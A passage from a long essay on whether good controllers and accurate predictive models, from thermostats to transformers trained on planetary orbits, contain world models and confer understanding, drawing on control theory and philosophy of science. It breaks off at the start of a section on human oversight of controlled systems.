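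Suppose that a heater's control unit can read the outdoor temperature but not the room's. The rule that keeps the room at 20 °C is

P = (20 − T_out)/5

which gives 4 kW at 0 °C, 3 kW at 5 °C and 2 kW at 10 °C. This rule does contain information about the room, since the 5 in it is R. But the theorem does not guarantee this for other systems. If a laboratory wants to keep a sample at 0 °C, it can leave it in melting ice in all weathers. The best rule then assigns the same response to every state, and we can learn nothing about the weather from it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise this objection and conclude that a rule without randomness is not meaningful evidence of a model.

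Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", although their title refers to every good one, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Conant and Ashby also concluded that there is no point in designing a regulator without first building a model, which Ziegler and Nichols's tuning method refutes. Their definition of "good" is odd as well, because it depends on how predictable the outcome is, and a room that is always at 35 °C is as predictable as one that is always at 20 °C.

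Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to repair the theorem using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A regulator is good if the record of the output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. Let Δ be the difference in bits, and let M be the number of bits that descriptions of the world and the regulator have in common. The theorem states that, given the regulated output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

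constant × 2^M × 2^(−Δ)

so a pair with little in common becomes very unlikely as Δ grows. The probabilities come from a prior that favours short programs, and this limits what the theorem can show about real devices. A thermostat can be described in a few hundred bits, so it cannot share more than that with the weather. It can still turn a complicated winter of temperatures into a nearly constant record, with a Δ of many thousands of bits. The theorem would rate this combination as extremely improbable, yet most houses have one.

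### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a more exact result in control theory in 1976. If a controller for a linear plant must completely remove the effect of a class of disturbances, and keep doing so when the plant's parameters change slightly, then the controller must contain a copy of the equations that generate the disturbances.

The integral term of a PID controller is the simplest case. A constant disturbance w obeys dw/dt = 0. The integral x of the error e obeys dx/dt = e, which takes the same form, dx/dt = 0, once the error is zero. If the outdoor temperature follows a sine wave with a 24-hour period, an integral term leaves a small daily ripple in the room's temperature. To remove the ripple completely, the controller needs two more states that can oscillate by themselves with the same period.

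This proves that certain good controllers contain a model of the weather. That model does not include R or C, and the same oscillating states would work in a different house as long as the loop stayed stable. The principle therefore gives little support to the first premise, which is about a model of the plant.

Ruffini notes that the principle in its full strength is a linear result, and that nonlinear versions need further conditions on the plant. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version that does not require linearity. In it, a controller models another system if we can assign one of the controller's states to each state of that system in such a way that the two stay in step as time passes. The proof needs four assumptions:

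- An environment acts on the plant, nothing acts on the environment, and the controller receives the full state of the plant.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, without responding to the plant.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the plant and the controller.

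The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Concluding that it models only the environment requires the fourth, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice. They also consider the third assumption strong. A controller that has to hold a noisy plant within a margin must keep responding to it, as our thermostat does between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. Even when all four assumptions hold, the model may be trivial. A controller with only one state satisfies the definition for any system, since we can assign that state to everything.

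### A model that the observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change the meaning of "having a model". In their account, an observer attributes beliefs to the regulator by assigning to each of its internal states a set of states that the environment might be in. The attribution is consistent if these sets change as a reasoner's beliefs would after each action and sensor reading, except that the reasoner may forget things.

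A simplified thermostat illustrates this. Suppose that the room's temperature is a whole number that rises by one degree an hour when the heater is on and falls by one degree an hour when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19, off at 21 and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts on at 19, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. From this list, an observer can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

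These beliefs update properly. If the room is at 19 or 20 with the heater on, it must go to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches off, and 21 is among the temperatures attributed to the "off" state. If the sensor reads 20, the thermostat stays on, and the attributed belief remains "19 or 20". This is a case of forgetting, because a careful reasoner would have ruled out 19.

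The general proof works the same way. A regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable combined states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The observer derives the beliefs from that set. The proof requires no further assumptions, and the regulator does not have to observe its whole environment.

The result is general enough to apply even to a doorstop, an example that Virgo and colleagues give themselves. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer always attributes the same belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They put a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue, at the other extreme, and admit that there is more to say about what separates the two.

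The theorem makes the first premise true as worded, but the premise loses most of its use. To attribute beliefs to the thermostat, we had to supply the rule that the room warms by a degree an hour with the heater on, because the thermostat supplied only "on" and "off". An observer who has to know how the plant works before attributing a model to the controller cannot learn how the plant works from that model. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer chooses the goal, so a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same device.

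### Choices that reveal a model

A stronger conclusion is possible if the controller must do more than hold one set point. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. They mean a predictor that estimates the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers have also used the term for video generators, learned simulators and even rules for choosing actions.

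The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. It can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Its goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

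To extract the model, we offer the agent choices and note where it changes sides. Suppose that a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with a probability of 0.3 that we do not know. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It must push the door ten times, and the door must open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot has to commit itself to one of these with its first action. Its chances are:

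| r | Door opens at most r times | Door opens more than r times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to choose "more than" at r = 2 and "at most" at r = 3, because the other choice would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. If a perfect robot makes the same switch, p must lie between 0.26 and 0.35. With more pushes, we can narrow the range. By repeating this for every state and action, we can recover all the probabilities without looking inside the robot.

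Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is 0.75 at a depth of 2, which is no constraint because any guess between 0 and 1 would be within 0.5 of the truth. At a depth of 101, the bound is 0.075. To reduce it to 0.01, the agent would have to handle goals more than 5,500 steps deep.

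The bound is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. A highly competent agent could therefore carry almost no information about an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, and in an engineered plant that event might be a dangerous fault.

The theorem assumes that the agent does well at every goal, although the proof uses only a small selection of them. When Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

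### Why immediate goals are different

The argument fails for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose one action leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. The best agent takes the first action, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so its choice shows only which action is better. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, cannot be used to put any useful limit on the individual probabilities.

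With the door, the robot needed more than a ranking of its options. Before the first push, it had to weigh ten future pushes against a number. I think this commitment in advance matters as much as the depth of the goals. A feedback controller such as our thermostat avoids it by correcting each error after it appears, so it never has to calculate in the evening how often the heater will run before morning.

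The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues explicitly avoid claims about what the agent knows. If two variables change in the same time step, the recovered probabilities are generally compatible with either one causing the other, and an agent can achieve all its goals without information about which causes which. Earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt suggests that the agent would need this information to cope with changes in the environment itself.

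### Hidden states and random choices

The original theorem requires an agent that sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. An agent that chooses at random must have a failure rate below one half, because an agent can toss a coin between two exclusive options and succeed at least half as often as the best agent without any information about p. The error bound is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101.

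Simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not randomise. Suppose a perfect robot at the same door must choose between one push that opens it and several pushes in a row that all fail. If each push has a probability p = 0.3 of opening the door, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, so the robot prefers them to one success. Four have a probability of 0.24, so it prefers the success. From these two choices alone, we can infer that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

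More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually take the required action in the required state as often as necessary, and its chance of success then depends only on p. The only decision that matters is its first action, which commits it to one of the options.

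However, the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without any sign that it has. Someone who can see those states has to define the goals and judge whether the agent has achieved them. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need the underlying probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

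For most engineered plants, goals concern measured outputs. In the two-state room model, any goal that involves only the heater and the thermometer has the same chance of success under both versions of the model. An agent that is perfect for one version is therefore perfect for the other, and its choices cannot show which version describes the house. The same is true of the two boilers. The extension thus shows that hidden states alone do not remove an agent's need to contain predictive information, but not that success at the goals engineers actually set would reveal those states.

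### One set point or many goals

The first premise is false as stated, because a controller can hold a set point very well without containing a model of the plant, or while containing one only in the loose sense in which an observer could say that a doorstop does. A narrower version is true. If a system achieves many different goals, each requiring many steps, nearly as often as the best possible system could, then its choices contain enough information to predict how its environment responds, though whether such a predictor amounts to understanding is a separate question.

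The heated room shows the difference between the two. Suppose a controller must bring the room from 15 °C to 20 °C by 7 a.m., starting the 4 kW heater as late as possible. With R = 5, C = 4 and 5 °C outside, it has to start the heater 13.9 hours ahead. If C were 2, it would have to start 6.9 hours ahead, and with the original C and 10 °C outside, 8.1 hours ahead. A fixed timer could be set correctly for one of these cases by luck or by trial and error. A controller that chose the right time for every combination of weather, starting temperature and target would have to contain the equivalent of R and C, even if only as a long table of starting times. If we knew the heater's power and two of those times for different weather, we could calculate both constants. We could not calculate either from a thermostat that had kept the same room at 20 °C for ten years unless we also recorded the weather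 and how long the heater ran.

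## Understanding: whether accurate prediction is enough

If we can calculate R and C from two starting times, then the controller that chose those times contains information about the room. The second premise of the three-step argument is the stronger claim that to contain an accurate predictive model of a system is to understand it. Whether that is true depends on what understanding requires. Philosophers of science have given several answers, which lead to different conclusions about whether the controller understands the room.

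### Explanation as prediction after the event

Carl Hempel came closest to defending the premise. In 1948, he and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from true statements, which must include at least one general law and the particular conditions. For the room, the law is the heat balance, and the conditions are R = 5 K/kW, 3 kW of heating and 5 °C outside, so the room settles at 20 °C. The same deduction explains the temperature if someone makes it after reading the thermometer and predicts the temperature if they make it beforehand. Hempel saw no logical difference between explanation and prediction, a view philosophers call the symmetry thesis.

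Hempel's thesis is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The argument that prediction amounts to understanding depends on the second claim, which Hempel himself considered open to question by 1965. He discussed Koplik spots, which appear inside the cheeks shortly before the measles rash. A doctor who sees the spots can predict the rash, but the spots don't seem to explain it, since the virus causes both.

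We can build a similar counterexample from the room's own equation. We rearrange it as T_out = T − RP and correctly deduce from an indoor temperature of 20 °C and 3 kW of heating that it is 5 °C outside. The law and the conditions are true, but they do not explain why it is 5 °C outside.

With clean data, the black-box and grey-box versions of the hourly equation have the same coefficients, so the same conclusions follow from both. On Hempel's account, the grey-box model can explain more only if its equation is a law and the black-box equation is not. That is plausible, because the heat balance follows from the conservation of energy, while the black-box equation's three fitted numbers summarise one house over one winter. But philosophers have never agreed on how to distinguish a law from a regularity that happens to hold, so Hempel's account is of limited help in comparing the two models.

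### Forecasting without a theory

Stephen Toulmin used history to argue against equating science with prediction. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), he compared the astronomers of ancient Babylon with the Greek philosophers of Ionia. The Babylonians worked out from long records when an eclipse of the moon could occur and when the new moon would first be visible. They found, for example, that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. Their arithmetic required no idea of what the moon is or why it goes dark. The Ionians had many such ideas. Anaximander thought that the moon was an opening in a ring of fire and that it went dark when the opening closed, but he could forecast almost nothing with this theory.

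Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians could forecast very well but lacked understanding, and that the Ionians were doing something closer to the main business of science. By this standard, a black-box model of the room is Babylonian because it does arithmetic on past readings. The 223-month rule works like "same as last hour", with a much longer lag. A grey-box model is partly Ionian because it includes a heat balance, but the engineer still fits R and C in the Babylonian way.

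The comparison favours the Ionians less than Toulmin's conclusion suggests, because Anaximander was wrong about the ring of fire. A false theory can make people feel that they understand something when they don't, and failed forecasts are one of the few ways to find out. Kristensen and colleagues' first bioreactor model had a clear physical interpretation, but its very bad simulation of the second batch exposed a mistake in it. Toulmin gives good reason to think accurate prediction is not enough for understanding, but we still want an explanatory theory to pass tests of any predictions it makes.

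### What if things had been different?

We can describe more precisely what the Babylonians lacked using James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this account, an explanation must enable us to answer questions about how the outcome would have changed if someone had intervened on its causes, which Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. He defines an intervention on a variable as a change that can affect the outcome only through that variable. A relation is explanatory if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions, and it explains more if it would hold under a wider range of them.

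This deals with both counterexamples to Hempel, because heating the living room would not warm the air outside and removing the spots would not prevent the rash.

A black-box model is not a complete failure by Woodward's standard. If somebody varied the heating independently of the weather while recording the data, the model can tell us correctly how warm the room would have been with 4 kW instead of 3. That explains, to a degree, why the room is warmer tonight than last night. Questions about the house itself are different. The table gives the coefficients after two alterations, with the heating at 3 kW and 5 °C outside as before:

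| Change to the house | a | b | c | Settled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.244 | 0.049 | 20 °C |
| Insulation doubles R | 0.975 | 0.247 | 0.025 | 35 °C |
| A water tank doubles C | 0.975 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 20 °C |

The formulas for a, b and c contain R and C, so someone with the grey-box model can calculate the last two rows before anyone changes the house. Someone with only the three fitted numbers can't tell which of them the insulation will change. Insulation hardly changes b, although one might expect it to increase b by making the heater more effective. The room gets warmer because it keeps more of its heat from one hour to the next.

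Answers from a grey-box model can still be wrong if its fitted parameters are wrong. If the fit omitted a refrigerator and put R at 5.96, any answer about insulation calculated from the model would be wrong. In the house with the gas boiler, answers about a new boiler would depend on whichever efficiency the search happened to find.

Very accurate predictions can leave such questions open in biology too. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The survey *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) cites structural biologists who point out that it can correctly predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature that chain would never exist alone or without its haem group. The network learned the results of folding and not the energies that drive it. Haem is not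 among its inputs, so it gives the same shape with or without haem, and we cannot use it to find out what would happen in a cell that had run out of haem.

One could defend the second premise by requiring accurate predictions under every intervention, including changes to the walls. On Woodward's account, the premise would then be true almost by definition. But it would be much harder to show that any model met this requirement, because held-out data from an unaltered house cannot be used to test predictions about altered ones.

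### Seeing the consequences without calculating

A very long table could contain correct answers to Woodward's questions even if nobody had read it. By contrast, Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. His test of intelligibility is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules that speed up when heated can see that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

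The heat balance passes this test for most engineers. They can see at once that insulation will make the room warmer and slower to respond, and that a water tank will make it slower to respond but no warmer in the end. Few could see such effects in the two-lag ARX equation with its coefficient of −1.6, and nobody could see them in the weights of a six-state recurrent network.

However, the test does not always favour models that come from physics. A large finite-element simulation can fail it, while an operator who has spent months with a black-box simulator may have an excellent sense of how it will respond. De Regt would presumably count this as a skill but not as understanding, because he also requires an explanation, and remembering many simulator runs does not provide one.

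If de Regt is right, the second premise is wrong in form as well as in substance, because intelligibility is a relation between a theory and the people who use it. A model therefore cannot be intelligible by itself, however accurate it is, and the same theory may be intelligible to one generation of scientists but not to another.

### Missing evidence or a model nobody understands?

Hempel and Toulmin were thinking of theories that people write down. Neural networks raise the question of whether people can use a model they do not understand to understand a phenomenon. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they can. In her view, the usual obstacle is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the network's opacity.

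Her first example is a model anyone can follow. In the 1970s, Thomas Schelling asked whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed every coin to stay where it was in a minority. This showed how segregation could arise, but not how it had arisen in any actual city, and researchers collected some limited evidence about that only years later. The model was fully transparent, so something other than opacity had kept it from explaining segregation.

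Nor do we need to know every detail of how a model works. Programmers can calculate a factorial in at least two quite different ways, and a climate scientist whose model uses factorials has no need to know which one is in the code. Sullivan thinks that much of the opacity of neural networks is of this harmless kind. She then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One predicts 78 diseases from medical records, after training on about 700,000 patients. It is more accurate than its rivals, but it has trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspect that this is because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test in the record reveals little about who is at risk. The network therefore seems partly to track doctors' decisions.
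- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.
- One guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, and its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it picked up on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

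Sullivan argues that we gain the most understanding from the network for moles and the least from the one for faces. The networks are equally opaque, so the difference must come from the evidence that links each one to its subject.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree. They accept that the link matters, but point out that the three cases cannot show that opacity is harmless. They are surely right, since comparing three houses with the same insulation and different heaters can't show that insulation doesn't matter, even if it shows that heaters do.

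Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. We know what a factorial is before anyone programs it, so we can leave the programming to others. A network that reads handwritten digits is supposed to calculate a function that nobody can write down. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and we know the right answer for only tens of thousands of them. Sullivan concedes that we understand very little if we know only a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks we know more than this about neural networks, because developers know how they trained and tested their networks and can map which parts of an image influenced an output. Räz and Beisbart reply that such a map describes the network's behaviour only close to a single image, and that some mapping methods have failed basic checks.

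Their main argument is that a network gives us explanatory understanding of a phenomenon only if we know why the network succeeds, because it could be succeeding for the wrong reasons. They grant that we can learn about correlations or get hypotheses from an opaque network, which is a weaker kind of understanding.

Both sides have discussed a neural network that medical researchers trained to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The network was highly accurate. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and they had in fact died less often, because hospitals treated them more intensively. Anyone who had used the network to decide whom to treat would have sent home some of the patients who needed treatment most. The intensive treatment had hidden the danger of asthma in the records, much as the thermostat had hidden the effect of the heater.

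Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, attributes the problem here to a poor link, a mismatch between what the network represented and what the doctors wanted to know, rather than to a poorly understood model. On her view, a model leads people to an explanation but is not one itself. They must then support the explanation with outside evidence, for example by comparing an opaque model with a readable one. Räz and Beisbart hold that we cannot separate the link from the model, because finding out which features a network relies on is part of understanding the network.

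The two gas boiler models support Sullivan's view that evidence can be the whole problem, since it took a plug-in heater to tell them apart even though both are completely transparent. But opacity makes it harder to know which evidence to collect. The researchers noticed the asthma problem because a readable model, trained on the same data, had produced it as an explicit rule. Without that rule, they would have had no particular reason to check asthma among the other items in a medical record. I therefore think Räz and Beisbart are right about most large networks in practice, although a sufficiently thorough set of experiments could in principle make up for a model's opacity.

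Some of the remaining disagreement is about the standard for understanding. Suppose a sealed simulator accepts any R and C and has passed every test we can devise. Its user can get correct answers to Woodward's questions about the room, but may be unable to anticipate any of the answers without running it. De Regt requires that ability for understanding.

### Learned models as phenomenological models

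Sullivan has since developed the comparison with Schelling's checkerboard, arguing in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that neural networks work in science much like toy models, which are very simple and unlike anything real. Networks are not simple, but their developers distort the subject in many ways, for instance by shrinking every photograph of a mole to 299 by 299 pixels. She argues that distortion need not matter. A portrait with its colours inverted supports the same conclusions about the sitter as the original, provided that we know how to undo the inversion. Similarly, a network can represent its subject if we have a key for translating facts about the network into facts about the world. She acknowledges that we may not have the key.

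Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, rejects the comparison. She thinks learned models are better understood as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in a phenomenon without describing what produces them. Such a model is already grounded in data, but we don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies it captures. She calls this mechanism uncertainty.

This seems to me a better description of black-box models of plants. Schelling started with a mechanism and no data. An engineer who fits an ARX model to a week of readings does the reverse, and the model is clearly about this particular room. A grey-box modeller proposes a mechanism and tests it on data at the same time. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare learned models with phenomenological ones, and conclude that people mostly build learned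 models without drawing on the relevant field's theory.

The data support a model only under the conditions in which they were collected. The thermostat's records are grounds for trusting a model in which heating cools the room, as long as the thermostat controls the heating. Once someone switches it off, the model's connection to the room is in doubt because we did not know the mechanism. Link uncertainty and mechanism uncertainty are therefore hard to separate when the question is about an intervention. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a related argument about learning from large observational data sets. Many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data, so he considers neither successful predictions nor a coherent explanation sufficient evidence of having found the right one. His warning about coherence matters because it is easy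 to make up a plausible physical story for almost any set of coefficients.

By Woodward's standard, a phenomenological model can explain, although some philosophers hold that only a description of the mechanism does. For example, people routinely explain why a helium balloon expanded by saying that it got warmer and citing the ideal gas law, which does not refer to molecules. This counts as a real explanation, if a shallow one, because warming the gas would make it expand. Likewise, a black-box model fitted to data from a properly varied heater can be used to explain why the room warmed up tonight, though not why the heater has that effect.

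### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion provides a test in which everybody knows the right answer. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This was enough to forecast their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learns to forecast orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

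Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions in randomly generated solar systems, using Newton's laws but leaving out the pull of the planets on each other. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, or token. They then trained a transformer, the design used in most language models, with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next one. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error, and it could also generate long orbits accurately.

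They then looked for a world model, meaning a representation of the true state rather than just a predictor. Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how the network learns. An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some functions over others when more than one fits the data. If a network represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them, and it should generalise on the basis of those variables.

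The probe is easiest to follow in another of their experiments. A walker moves along a line with five positions, and the network sees only a list of moves: left, right or stay. Two different lists that end at the same position leave the walker in the same state. The test goes as follows:

1. Assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the five positions at random.
2. Show the trained network a small set of lists with the number of the final position as a label, and continue its training on these.
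3. Have it label lists that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this with many other random assignments.

A network that represents the position should give the same label to any two lists of moves that end in the same place. It should also often give different labels to lists that end in different places, since otherwise it could pass the first test by labelling everything 0. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. An LSTM did better, at 0.78 and 0.92. Yet both networks' top prediction for the next move was always legal.

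Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that the networks had learned about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

The orbit test used 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. It compared the transformer with an "oracle", a model that received these quantities directly. The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

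Finally, they trained it further to predict the force on a planet and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The oracle's predictions led to Newton's law every time.

The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because the oracle was given the masses. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its own mass is, so a record of positions contains very little information about that mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to it. Newton could have worked out a planet's acceleration from such a record but not the force on it, for the same reason that we could not work out the boiler's efficiency. The missing masses cannot be the whole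 explanation, because a network that had found the acceleration should at least have produced formulas in which distance mattered. I am also cautious about concluding that the network contains five different laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even for poor predictions, and an odd formula may describe only the errors.

The result is still strong evidence against the second premise. Few engineers see an R² of 0.9999 on new cases, yet the model that achieved it here had almost no ability to answer questions that anyone with Newton's theory could answer. Vafa and colleagues also mention earlier work in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover the law of gravity from orbits, using a grey-box model, a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

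### Kepler's network and Newton's network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed for reasons that can be corrected without building in the laws of motion. One reason they give is that the token for each of the 7,000 intervals starts with a random internal code, so the network initially has no information that intervals 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent. From the codes in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, Liu and colleagues could recover position only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

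They therefore gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. As in other models, errors accumulated in free run, and the simulated planets tended to fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the new transformer forecast orbits better than any version that used tokens.

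The most interesting change was to the context length, which is how many past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues looked inside the networks with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to reproduce some quantity such as the force. Their results were approximately:

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
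|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the network with a long memory represented orbits in Kepler's way, and the one with a short memory represented them in Newton's way. It is not hard to see why. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + FΔt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the force term bends it. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with the sun's pull and the time step that Liu and colleagues used, the straight line misses the next position by 0.04, and the force term corrects nearly all of that error. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so calculating the force is the obvious way for the network to reduce its error. With a hundred positions, it can fit the ellipse and continue along it.

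The network that fitted ellipses also made the better long-range forecasts. An engineer choosing between the two by free-run error would therefore discard the one that represents the force. This is about as direct a counterexample to the second premise as one could expect from an experiment.

The experiment compares two networks with different amounts of information, and the ranking reflects that difference as well as the difference in what they represent. It does not show that Newton's law forecasts badly. With two positions 0.2 time units apart, an error of 0.01 in one of them changes the estimated velocity by 0.05, which alone puts the forecast off by about 0.1 after ten steps. A hundred positions let such errors average out. An astronomer would use all hundred to estimate the current position and velocity, then apply Newton's law, and would probably do at least as well as the ellipse.

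The probes are also limited evidence. According to the equation above, each component of the force is close to a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A network that has the first two among its internal values and predicts the third accurately will therefore pass a linear probe for those components almost automatically. The probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is more convincing because the strength is not such a weighted sum. Even so, a probe shows only that someone can extract a quantity from a network, not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues criticize probes in general for this reason, and it was partly why they tested how a network learns.

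Liu and colleagues speculate that a network of Newton's kind would predict better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. It seems likely for some situations. If a passing object knocked a planet off course, such a network could continue the new orbit from two positions after the collision, while a network that fitted an ellipse to a hundred positions would be combining positions from two different orbits. Neither network could predict the effect of a change in the sun's mass. Newton's law implies that a planet in a circular orbit would escape for good if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, but every orbit in the training data had the same sun, so neither network could learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

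The researchers simulated all of these orbits from a law they already knew. Real observations would include measurement errors and the effects of other planets' gravity. More importantly, Liu and colleagues could test for the force and the shape of the ellipse only because they knew which formulas to look for, which they list among the limitations of their method. For a plant whose physics nobody knows, researchers would have no list of candidate formulas to test.

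### Information, competence and comprehension

Much of the second premise's appeal comes from using the word "understanding" for three different things. A model can contain information, a person or machine can be competent, and, for the purposes of this argument, only a person can comprehend why the system behaves as it does.

The fitted hourly equation contains the information that R is 5, even if it is in a file that nobody opens. That information does not guarantee competence, because the file cannot control a heater by itself. A controller that starts the heater at the right time in any weather is competent, and the theorems on agents with many goals show that this kind of competence requires predictive information. But a caretaker who has looked after the building for thirty years may be just as good at it and be unable to say why the heater needs longer on some mornings. A physicist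 may know exactly why and still do a worse job than the caretaker in the first week.

Comprehension is harder to acquire than the other two because it depends on what a particular person can do with the information. Buijsman and Durán quote Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter. The same model can therefore be opaque to a building's owner and clear to the engineer who built it, and it can become clear to the owner later. Comprehension also includes knowing when to distrust the model. Michels (2026) discusses an account on which scientific understanding is a grasp of how things depend on one another, and objects that it leaves out scientists' awareness of their models' limitations. Someone who comprehends the heated room knows that an open window changes R and will stop using the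 old value when the window is open, even though the equation still produces forecasts with it.

The second premise is therefore true only if "understand" means no more than "contain information", in which case it is trivial. An accurate predictor may lack the information needed to answer questions about changes, as Vafa and colleagues' transformer did. Even if a predictor contains that information, people may not have learned it. Liu and colleagues' network with a context of two positions represented the force of gravity almost perfectly, but nobody learned the law of gravity from it, because the researchers had needed Newton's formula to find that representation.

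## Oversight: what the people responsible for a system need to know

The third premise of the three-step argument is that the people who oversee a well-controlled system have access to the understanding in it. People might learn how a plant works by running it every day. Psychologists have tested this by having volunteers control a small simulated plant and then asking them how it behaves.

### A sugar factory that people can run but not explain

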